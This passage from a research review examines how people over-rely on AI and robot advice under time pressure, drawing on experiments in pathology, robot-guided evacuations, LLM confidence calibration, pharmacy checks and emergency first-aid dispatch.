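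Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested this with advice that appeared at the start. They had 47 people predict whether students would pass or fail a class, using ten facts about each student and an AI's prediction. The researchers said the AI was 85% accurate, although only 58% of the predictions in the test were right. Eight of the 36 predictions were errors that the researchers planted by reversing correct ones.

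Participants rejected 48% of the planted errors when they had 10 seconds per student and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with the AI on about 10% of the other cases whatever the time limit, so the extra time seems to have helped them catch errors they were able to recognise, rather than making them disagree more often overall. Each person saw only two planted errors at each time limit, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 27 percentage points.

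A larger experiment in the same paper, with 479 people, was less encouraging, because a few extra seconds did little to reduce the influence of a wrong AI answer once people had seen it. One group had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. On low-confidence cases where the AI was wrong, this group was right 37.5% of the time, hardly better than the 36.4% for people who had about 18 seconds for every case. People who also had 25 seconds but never saw the AI's prediction were right 61.8% of the time.

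In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), participants first answered spatial reasoning or counting questions alone, then had a limited time to weigh the AI's suggestion. They generally stuck to their first answers, but followed the AI more often when they had longer to reconsider. Cutting the time for the first answer had different effects in the two tasks.

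Less time made people follow the AI more in one experiment and less in the other, and anchoring can explain both results. Rastogi's participants started from the AI's answer and Cao's from their own, and in each case time pressure kept people close to the answer they started from. The trauma physicians who kept their wrong answers after seeing correct advice fit the same pattern.

One result from the alien puzzles fits less well. People who answered first accepted 44% of the second-best or wrong advice with timers and 36% without, although anchoring on their own answers should have reduced the figure. The rise is small enough to be chance, or the timers may have forced people into first answers they did not much believe in and so were willing to drop.

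Asking for a first answer can therefore protect people from bad advice, but it can also stop them from using good advice. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared showing advice before and after people gave their own first reading of an X-ray. Swaroop and colleagues cite clinical imaging research in which the order made no difference to the time taken, and warn that experts may pay less attention to advice once they have worked out their own answer. An untrained caller has little knowledge to protect, and asking "What do you think you should do?" would use up time and might fix a bad idea in the caller's mind.

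### Pathologists with ten seconds per slide

The closest recent test with medical staff is by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants estimated the same images again with an AI's prediction on the screen. Half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown.

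This design avoids a problem that affects most such experiments. The researchers had an unaided answer to compare with, but participants did not have to commit to one just before seeing the advice. A common measure of how far advice moves someone is:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If a pathologist first says 20%, the AI says 40% and the pathologist's final answer is 30%, the weight on the AI's estimate is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a statistical model based on the same idea and estimated the weight at 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. A second measure of reliance also rose, from 0.48 to 0.54, and that increase was statistically significant.

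The model probably overestimates the AI's influence. A pathologist's second estimate and the AI's prediction both depend on what is in the image, so they would agree to some extent even if the pathologist never saw the prediction. The first estimates were also less accurate under the countdown, which could by itself increase the weight the model gives the AI. A group that made both estimates without AI would have helped separate these effects.

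More reliance did not mean worse estimates. This is how far the average estimate was from the true percentage:

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| With AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |

The AI reduced the average error by 1.9 points without the countdown and by 3.1 points with it. The difference between those reductions was not significant, but it was in the same direction as in the alien puzzles, where advice helped hurried people more.

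Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often someone first put an image on the correct side of a 25% threshold that matters for genetic testing, then moved to the wrong side, where the AI's prediction was. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% each. That percentage makes overreliance look rare because the error was possible only when the person's first answer was right and the AI's prediction was wrong, which was not the case for most estimates.

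Errors in those cases averaged 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, and the researchers conclude that time pressure made overreliance more severe. But each condition had only 19 such cases and the errors varied widely, so the difference could easily be chance. A rough 95% interval runs from errors 4 points smaller with the countdown to 21 points larger.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, examined cases where the AI repeated a pathologist's mistake. Pathologists relied more on predictions that matched their earlier wrong estimates, but time pressure appeared to weaken this tendency. Hurried pathologists may have taken the AI's number without considering whether it agreed with their own. The two papers share participants and data, so they are not independent evidence.

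*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) varied the speed of the AI instead of the time limit. Seventeen people searched for targets in a virtual drone task with either a fast, less accurate AI or a slow, more accurate one. When the AI misled them, they were right 50.2% of the time with the fast AI and 61.1% with the slow one. The paper's explanation is that people complied instantly with fast advice and hesitated over slow advice. But the two AIs also differed in accuracy, so speed may not fully explain the difference.

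Combining the answers of eight people raised accuracy to 100% with the slow AI but to no more than 74.1% with the fast one. Adding more people does not correct errors when everyone follows the same bad advice.

Nobody appears to have repeated the alien experiment. Research on automation in general is also divided. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on automation more under time limits and another in which they relied on it less. The order of the advice may explain some of this disagreement, but nobody has tested both orders while controlling the time for each step separately.

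### A robot guide and a corridor full of smoke

People watching a red timer in an experiment know that no patient will die. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tried to make the danger feel real. Their experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because a hidden researcher controlled the robot and it could not hold a conversation. But it is still one of the few experiments in which people had to decide whether to follow a machine while an alarm sounded.

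*People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (Schneier, 2016) describes an experiment in which a robot first led each participant to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. For some, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. The researchers then closed the door and filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. Participants did not know that the study was about emergencies.

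When participants opened the door, they saw the robot with its emergency sign lit. It pointed them to an exit at the back of the building, although a doorway marked with exit signs was nearby, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, and half had seen it perform badly minutes before. Computerworld reported that all 26 had seen it perform badly, which makes the result sound stronger than it was.

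That half had only 13 people, so the true refusal rate could be as high as about 25%. Still, the result shows that a recent mistake did not deter most people.

The researchers then tried more obvious failures on small numbers of people. The study had 42 participants in total, according to R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), which leaves 16 for all the follow-up conditions. Five people saw the robot stop moving and heard a researcher say it had broken down, but they too followed it when the alarm went off, according to Computerworld. In another condition, two people followed the robot's directions towards a dark room with furniture piled inside.

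The Georgia Tech Research Institute says that participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, said the team had set out to ask whether people would trust rescue robots, but now thought it might be more important to ask how to keep people from trusting them too much.

### Other reasons to follow the robot

According to the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016), the researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure, which people were more likely to trust under the time pressure of an emergency. Grace and colleagues proposed much the same about ChatGPT's authoritative manner as a dispatcher. The staged-fire experiment cannot confirm the explanation or show how much time pressure contributed, because every participant faced the same sign, smoke and alarm,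 and nobody had to choose a route in calm conditions.

Participants may also have been deferring to the experimenters. They had come to take part in a study, and the study's robot had already led them to one room, so following it again was the obvious way to cooperate. A researcher's announcement that the robot had broken down might have weakened this motive, but participants could have assumed that someone had since repaired it.

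Some people may have suspected that the smoke was part of the experiment. They would have had no reason to look for the safest exit, and may have been curious to see where the robot was going. This is a serious problem for any staged emergency, because people who realize it is staged behave as if they are in no danger.

Following the robot may also have been reasonable. The smoke was in the hallway through which participants had entered, so it made sense to leave by the back of the building. The robot's sign identified it as an emergency guide, and getting lost on the way to a meeting room does not prove that a machine has the wrong evacuation route. In the main experiment, the robot's advice led to an exit, so people who followed it were not clearly overrelying on it, even if they trusted the robot more than its record justified. The dark room is better evidence of overreliance, but very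 few people faced it.

### Virtual mazes in which one failure mattered

The same group got quite different results on a computer screen. For *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), Robinette, Howard and Wagner recruited 106 people online for one experiment and 129 for another. Participants chose whether to have a robot guide, then had to find the exit of a virtual office building. After one round, they chose again for a second building.

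Some robots went straight to the exit within 30 seconds. Others wandered for up to 90 seconds before finding it, or led people to a corner with no exit and stopped. One method of creating urgency was to offer money for a quick escape, and the other was to set a time limit for survival.

Reported trust fell by 53% when the robot performed badly. Saying that they trusted the robot was closely correlated with participants' choosing to use it (0.745), and those who lost trust mostly preferred to find their own way. An earlier report on these experiments, *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2015), found a significant loss of trust after a single failure.

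That correlation is far higher than the average of 0.15 in Patton's review, perhaps partly because of the questionnaire. Just after participants chose whether to use the robot, they were asked whether they had trusted it in making that choice. Someone who had used it would find it awkward to say no, so the answers may reflect both trust and a wish to be consistent.

The maze and fire experiments differed in more than the apparent danger, so comparing them doesn't establish that people are sensible about robots on a screen and lose their judgement when they smell smoke. In the mazes, people decided whether to use the robot again for the same task it had just failed, whereas in the real building it failed at finding a meeting room and then offered to lead an evacuation. Online participants also chose before the round began, without a robot in front of them pointing the way.

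People can only lose trust after a failure if they notice it. While planning the maze experiments, the researchers tried a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Others watched a robot bump repeatedly into a wall and did not realise it had failed. The researchers kept only the failures that people could recognise, so the results apply to fairly obvious mistakes.

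### Later evacuations and guidance in a headset

A later experiment supports the finding that people will follow a robot out of a building. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation*, researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning, and a robot offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. The experiment involved 112 people, alone or in groups, and 95.28% followed the robot. The surprise alarm makes it somewhat less likely that they were just playing along, although they still knew they were in a study. The result does not show whether people would follow a robot they had just seen fail.

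In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (2019), Wagner, Robinette and Howard reviewed their own experiments and acknowledged that some results conflicted with their theory of trust, which is based on how much risk a person takes by relying on a robot. They also discussed the difficulty of studying trust experimentally. Researchers have to make participants feel at risk without endangering them, and stronger protections make the situation less like an emergency.

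Newer guidance systems can show an AI's suggestion directly in a person's view. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had 32 people in headsets choose among four targets in a two-floor building under time pressure. An AI that was right 75% of the time suggested one of the targets. Participants saw the targets either on a small flat map or through the walls, at their actual positions.

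People relied on the AI less appropriately with the see-through view, mainly by accepting wrong suggestions. The researchers had expected the view to help people judge the AI, because they would not have to translate a map into real space. The realistic display and misleading impressions of distance seem to have contributed to the problem. Everyone worked under time pressure, so the experiment does not show how much of the overreliance came from being rushed. It does suggest that people can find guidance harder to question when it is made quicker to follow.

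Participants hesitated when the robot made an obvious mistake and pointed into a dark, blocked room. Bad first aid advice, such as ChatGPT's suggestion to raise a bleeding shoulder, is rarely so easy to spot.

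## Whether showing the AI's confidence helps people judge its advice

If callers can't tell good advice from bad, an AI dispatcher could help by indicating how sure it is. Grace and colleagues suggested confidence scores for this purpose after the bleeding experiment. Such signals help when the AI is surer of its right answers than of its wrong ones, and when the person has a better option than following doubtful advice. Many LLMs' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right, although some newer models do much better. An untrained bystander usually has no better option than to follow the advice, even when the AI is unsure.

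A confidence signal can become less accurate at several points before someone acts on it. Suppose an LLM assigns a 60% probability to "apply a tourniquet" being the right advice. If asked how sure it is, it may answer 95%. If nobody asks, it may write "Apply a tourniquet now", which a reader could take as near certainty.

### Internal probability and stated confidence

An LLM writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can treat the probability of the most likely letter, from A to D, as the model's internal confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. For trivia questions, they showed a small version of GPT-4o its own answer and measured the probability it gave to that answer being true.

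All three models are now old, but their internal probabilities were fairly informative. The models gave a random right answer a higher probability than a random wrong one 75% to 78% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Researchers call this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones *discrimination*.

Calibration is how closely an AI's stated confidence matches how often it is right, while discrimination is how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A perfectly calibrated AI may state the same confidence in every answer, which doesn't help people decide which ones to doubt. Another AI might state 99% confidence in answers that are right 80% of the time and 90% in answers that are right half the time. It is badly overconfident, but someone who knew this pattern could still use its confidence to tell which answers are more reliable.

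Users normally see only what the model writes. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) asked five LLMs to answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions and state how likely each answer was to be right. A program built the questions by combining facts from Wikidata, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. People recruited online answered some of the same questions.

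| | Right answers | Average stated confidence | Overestimate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 59 |
| Llama 3.2 | 61% | 94% | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 | 63% | 86% | 23 |
| GPT o1 | 73% | 95% | 22 |
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 |

All five models overestimated their accuracy, by roughly 20 to 60 percentage points. GPT-3.5 did worse than a coin toss, so its result may partly reflect how the program built the questions. The other four models' results are harder to dismiss, because people with similar accuracy were far less overconfident.

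Small drops in stated confidence went with large drops in accuracy. According to the trend that Sun and colleagues fitted, GPT-4o was right about 80% of the time when it stated 100% confidence and only about 54% of the time when it stated 90%. For o1, the figures were 86% and 58%. Few readers would expect accuracy that low from an answer given with 90% confidence.

Training may explain why LLMs sound surer than their internal probabilities justify. Developers have people choose between answers, then train the model to produce answers like the ones people preferred. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people favour long, detailed explanations, so the model learns to be convincing whether or not it is right. They also suggest that once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it. They did not test either idea.

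### How newer models do

The best recent models are much better calibrated on medical exam questions. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 multiple-choice questions from each of 20 medical specialties and asked them to rate their certainty from 0 to 100 after each answer.

| Model | Right answers | Expected calibration error |
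|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

The top two models' true calibration errors may be even lower than the measured ones. The researchers calculated the error separately for each specialty and then averaged the results, and with only 100 questions, chance alone produces some error. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 90% of the time would still have a measured error of roughly 0.02 to 0.04.

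The models' average error ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, so a low overall error doesn't guarantee a low error for first aid. The exam questions also supplied the relevant facts, whereas a caller may leave out the most important one.

Results for older models are worse. *Across Generations, Sizes, and Types, Large Language Models Poorly Report Self-Confidence* tested 48 models on 300 gastroenterology questions, and even the best were substantially overconfident. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, a May 2026 paper on explaining scan reports to patients, the models' certainty was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of at most 0.124. Grok gave the maximum certainty rating to 69% of its answers.

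Outside medicine, recent models differ widely. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them deliberately unanswerable. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer stated with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, but a wrong one adds 0.81. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% each time scores 0.1875.

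Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better), while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, despite answering only 70.5% of the questions correctly, compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 82.7%. Since accuracy also improves the Brier score, the volunteer must have been better than Gemini at recognising which answers were doubtful.

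Faster models may be less well calibrated, which is a concern for a dispatcher that has to reply at once. Larger models scored better than smaller ones in the same generation, and GPT-5 scored worse on its low reasoning setting (0.141) than on its standard one (0.117). GPT-5's smaller versions were also less well calibrated on the medical questions. A voice assistant built on a small, fast model could therefore give less reliable confidence estimates than the top-ranked models.

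Overconfidence also persists in some more capable models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of AI agents answering questions, GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of about 98%, and about 82% of those answers were right. Claude Fable 5's confidence was close to its accuracy when the evidence was easy to find and slightly too high when the evidence was hard to find.

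Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It greatly overestimated its chances, though it tended to give higher odds to the conjectures it did settle. Letting the model choose probably made it look more overconfident, because it would tend to pick problems whose difficulty it had underestimated. The result still shows that a model's confidence can be far too high overall and yet be of some use in telling which problems it is more likely to solve.

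### What readers infer from an LLM's wording

Steyvers and colleagues also asked 301 participants to estimate the chance that the models' answers were right. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answer and usually an explanation, but never the model's internal probability.

In the first experiment, the explanations were in the model's ordinary style. In the second, the researchers had the model open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length. The table gives the expected calibration error, with the last column showing what happened when the wording matched the model's internal confidence:

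| Model | Internal probability | Readers, ordinary wording | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |

With ordinary wording, readers mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. They rated a right answer higher than a wrong one only about 60% of the time, not far above chance. Matched wording raised this to 65–69%.

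Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The median length was 115 words for GPT-3.5's long explanations and 34 words for its short ones. Readers seem to have treated length as a sign of quality.

Readers overestimated the models' accuracy partly because the researchers picked questions evenly across the models' confidence levels, which made the set unusually hard. The small version of GPT-4o was right on 63% of the trivia questions readers saw, but on 85% of the larger sample they came from. A reader who expected it to be right 80% of the time would have been too trusting in the experiment but about right on the larger sample.

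The benefit of matched wording is also less certain than it appears in the table, because nobody received matched wording throughout. Participants saw a balanced mix of the three confidence levels, and the researchers later kept only the estimates for which the wording happened to fit. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, readers' calibration error for GPT-3.5 was 0.203, which is still better than 0.264, but the improvement is about half as large as with the best cut-offs.

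Wording matched to the model's confidence did not help readers answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right in 39% of those cases. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know enough to find a better one.

### Adding an LLM's own number

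In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues had people answer questions and then revise their answers after seeing an LLM's answer, either alone or with its stated confidence. Seeing the LLM's answer raised people's accuracy by about 6 to 7 percentage points. Adding the LLM's confidence did not significantly increase that gain, but it did make people more overconfident. At the start, people overestimated their own accuracy by about 4 points. That overestimate grew by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw the LLM's confidence.

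People did not discount the LLM's less confident answers enough. When its confidence was between 80% and 90%, its answers did not make people more accurate, but their overestimate of their own accuracy grew by 13 to 16 points. Readers probably take 85% confidence as a strong recommendation, though for these models it was more a reason for caution.

### When the label points the wrong way

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues controlled when the AI's confidence label was misleading. They gave 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, saw an AI's answer labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was a script that gave the right answer to ten of the puzzles. People in a pilot study had been right about 26% of the time.

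The researchers called the AI's confidence "calibrated" on eight puzzles, where the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. They called it "miscalibrated" on seven, where the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The AI had medium confidence on the other five. Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

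This is an unusual definition of calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated AI gets some of its high-confidence answers wrong, and under this definition those answers would be miscalibrated. The 20-point gain therefore came from labels that always matched whether the answer was correct, which no real AI can provide. The 2-point gain came from labels that were always wrong, and real systems fall between these two cases.

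The puzzles also differed between the two groups, and everyone did them in the same order, so some of the difference may be due to the puzzles, as Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge.

The effect of each label is more useful for emergencies than the headline result. These percentages are approximate conversions of the odds in the paper:

| AI's stated confidence | People who gave up a right answer after wrong advice | People who replaced a wrong answer after right advice |
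|---|---|---|
| High | 32% | 65% |
| Medium | 7% | 41% |
| Low | 12% | 14% |

High confidence made wrong advice more harmful, as expected. But low confidence did more to stop people from using right advice than to protect them from wrong advice. It cut the rate at which people gave up a right answer for a wrong one from 32% to 12%, and the rate at which they corrected a wrong answer from 65% to 14%. For people who are usually wrong on their own, as these participants were, an AI that shows too little confidence can prevent more right answers than it preserves.

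Participants also rated confident advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the label fitted the answer made much less difference to these ratings (2.21 against 2.09).

### Telling people that the AI is overconfident

Li and colleagues studied calibration in a sense closer to the usual one. They varied an AI's average confidence but kept its accuracy at 70%. Participants first decided on their own whether a photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, and were right 65% of the time. They then saw the AI's answer with a confidence percentage, which averaged 60%, 70% or 80% depending on the group.

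| AI's average confidence | Gain in accuracy | Gain after people learned how the AI was calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

With a calibrated AI, people reached about 77% accuracy, higher than either they or the AI achieved alone. Shifting the AI's displayed confidence ten points in either direction removed about 40% of the gain. People followed more wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected more right advice from the underconfident one. People with a miscalibrated AI reported trusting it as much as the other group trusted the calibrated one, and only about a quarter of them noticed the problem.

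In a second experiment, the researchers told new participants whether their AI was underconfident, calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback during ten practice photos. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. Participants with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often (32%, down from 41%) but rejected right advice more often (80%, up from 73%), and their accuracy did not significantly improve.

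Participants who were warned that the AI was overconfident lost trust in its answers, which were as accurate as before. It would have been more sensible to keep using the AI and mentally lower its stated confidence. The warning may have contributed to the loss of trust, because it gave the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. But people also lost trust in the underconfident AI, although the example for that group described an AI that was right more often than it claimed.

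The disclaimers that Grace and colleagues suggested for first aid could backfire in the same way.

### Pharmacists checking pills

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) measured the speed and accuracy of 30 American pharmacists checking pill bottles. The pharmacists compared a photo of the pills in each bottle with a reference image, then accepted or rejected the bottle. Each checked 100 bottles with AI and 100 without.

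For half of the pharmacists, the AI only marked whether features such as colour, shape and imprint matched. The other half also saw a histogram of the probabilities behind its prediction. The real AI was right more than 98% of the time, but the researchers chose images that lowered its accuracy to 79%, so that pharmacists would see enough mistakes. The table shows how often pharmacists made the right decision:

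| Bottle and AI advice | Bottles per pharmacist | No AI | AI without histogram | AI with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI rejects it | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI accepts it | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI accepts it | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI rejects it | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All bottles | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

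Pharmacists with the histogram were 0.3 to 1.9 seconds faster than those with the simpler display in all four situations. They were also faster than without AI, except when the AI wrongly rejected the right drug. Extra information about confidence therefore doesn't have to slow professionals down, at least when they can take it in at a glance.

Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists from bad advice to accept a wrong drug, but the evidence is very weak. Each pharmacist saw only two bottles with such advice, so the comparison is between 25 and 23 right decisions out of 30.

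There is better evidence that the histogram made pharmacists more cautious. They caught more wrong drugs when the AI did too, but also rejected more of the right drugs that it had correctly accepted. The researchers cite an estimate that 1.5% of prescriptions contain a dispensing error. If the rates in the table held in a real pharmacy and the AI's advice was always right, then among 1,000 prescriptions the histogram would change the results by about:

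$$15 \times (0.961 - 0.918) \approx 0.6 \text{ more errors caught}$$

$$985 \times (0.992 - 0.941) \approx 50 \text{ more needless rejections}$$

That is about 80 extra checks for each additional error caught. The checks may be worthwhile in a pharmacy, where a second look takes seconds and the wrong drug can kill, but hesitating over correct instructions does more harm when someone is bleeding.

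The histogram may not have caused these differences, since each group had only 15 people. The pharmacists who saw it were also about seven years younger on average, and fewer of them worked in community pharmacies. The parts of the study with and without AI used different bottles.

### Why exaggerated confidence can help

An AI can also improve people's decisions by overstating its confidence. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022), people answered two-choice questions about the period of a painting, the city in a photo, whether an online comment was sarcastic, and a person's income level. They marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the advice on the same slider, and could then move their mark. The advice was presented as an AI's but was the average answer of earlier participants.

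About half the time, people did not move their marks, even though the advice was usually more accurate than they were. The researchers trained a model on this behaviour and used it to find how to present the advice to produce the best final answers. The resulting rule made the advice look more confident without changing the recommended answer.

The exaggerated version improved final accuracy on nearly all tasks. In a follow-up with British participants, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The improvement was statistically significant when the researchers combined the American and British results.

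The reason is that people were rejecting advice they should have followed. If the AI is right with probability $a$, the person is right with probability $h$, and their mistakes are independent, then when they disagree on a question with two possible answers, the AI is right this often:

$$\frac{a(1-h)}{a(1-h) + h(1-a)}$$

For paintings, the AI was right 90% of the time and people 64%, so the AI would be right in 84% of disagreements. Almost anything that persuades people to follow the AI on this task will raise their accuracy. For sarcasm, the AI was right 78% of the time and people 73%, so the AI would be right in only 57% of disagreements, and persuading people to follow it does little for their accuracy. This fits the finding that accuracy rose more on the tasks where the advice was more accurate.

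It may also explain why overconfidence did harm in Li and colleagues' experiment, which used a similar task. Their AI was right 70% of the time and people 65%. By the same formula, when only one of them was right, it would be the AI in only 56% of cases. Overconfidence pushed people towards the AI's answers, which made them give up nearly as many right answers as wrong ones. It also hid the information they needed to choose between the AI's answer and their own.

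When an AI knows far more first aid than the caller, the situation is more like the painting task. That is a reason to use the authoritative manner that Grace and colleagues gave ChatGPT, since hesitation would mostly stop callers from following good instructions. The reason is weaker if wrong advice does much more harm than right advice does good, because average accuracy doesn't account for that difference.

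The benefit of inflating the AI's confidence also depends on people not noticing. Once users learn that the numbers are inflated, they may discount them or stop trusting the advice altogether. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not study how users adapt over time. The researchers accept that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use. They also did not test it on experts, who may be right more often than the AI.

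### What would have to be true for a voice on the phone

In all of these experiments, people who were in no danger saw the AI's confidence on a screen, as text, a number, a label or a graphic. Li and colleagues note that they did not test high-risk decisions or confidence expressed in words. We therefore can't tell from these results alone whether a confidence signal would help a bystander who is listening to instructions.

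Showing the AI's confidence would help only if the AI were less confident when its advice is wrong for the particular casualty. Good calibration on exam questions does not establish this, because an AI can be rightly certain how to treat the case the caller described and still be wrong about the actual casualty. ChatGPT's advice to caller P15 about a shoulder wound, for example, depended on an unclear answer about breathing. A useful confidence signal would have to reflect doubt about the caller's description as well as about the treatment.

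A speaking AI would also have to convey doubt in very few words. Readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments responded to a phrase as short as "I am not sure", and Boie and colleagues cite evidence that expressions of uncertainty reduce overreliance on LLMs. But if the AI says "I'm not certain" as firmly as it says "press harder", callers may go by its tone. These experiments cannot show whether the words or the tone would have more influence, or whether a frightened person would notice either.

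Finally, the caller would need a better option than following the advice, and most would have none. Even with a well-calibrated percentage and time to think about it, they would have to weigh it against the possible benefit and harm. If right advice does an amount of good $B$ compared with doing nothing, and wrong advice does an amount of harm $H$, following it is worthwhile when the chance $p$ that it is right satisfies:

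$$p > \frac{H}{B + H}$$

If chest compressions did ten times as much good for someone in cardiac arrest as harm for someone who was not, they would be worth starting whenever the chance of an arrest was above 9%. For a step that could do as much harm as good, the threshold would be 50%. A caller whom the AI tells "I'm 40% sure" should therefore start compressions but not take the other step. An untrained caller would hear a reason to wait in both cases.

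The AI could weigh its own uncertainty and give the caller a plain instruction, using that uncertainty to decide when to ask another question or bring in a human dispatcher. Boie and colleagues suggest a similar approach for clinical use, in which a person reviews any answer whose confidence falls below a limit. They point out that a stricter limit also holds back more correct answers. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* uses the model's internal probabilities to counter its overconfidence, and an emergency system could use them too without giving the caller a number.

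This arrangement would spare callers from having to interpret the AI's confidence, but it would still depend on the AI reporting low confidence when it is wrong. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 26 wrong answers out of 123 when the evidence was hard to find. A rule that called in a human whenever the model's confidence fell below 90% would have caught four of them.

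## Why people's ratings of themselves and their AI teammate depart from results

People who use AI advice often misjudge how well they are doing. In the bleeding experiment, callers who failed to control the bleeding felt about as capable as those who succeeded. Experiments that compare people's scores with their own estimates suggest that this happens because people who hand a task to an AI judge their work by how good they think the AI is, and often don't find out whether the answer was right.

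Most of these experiments used puzzles, trivia or planning exercises. Only one, a search-and-rescue game from Delft University of Technology, resembles an emergency.

### Higher scores and inflated estimates

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people 20 logical reasoning questions from the US Law School Admission Test. In one experiment, 246 people had ChatGPT-4o beside the questions and had to send it at least one message about each. The researchers compared them with 3,543 people from an earlier study who had averaged 9.5 out of 20 on the same questions without AI. In a second experiment, 245 people used ChatGPT and 207 did not, and the researchers offered everyone a bonus for accurately estimating their own score.

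| Group | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT, first experiment | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| With ChatGPT, second experiment | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
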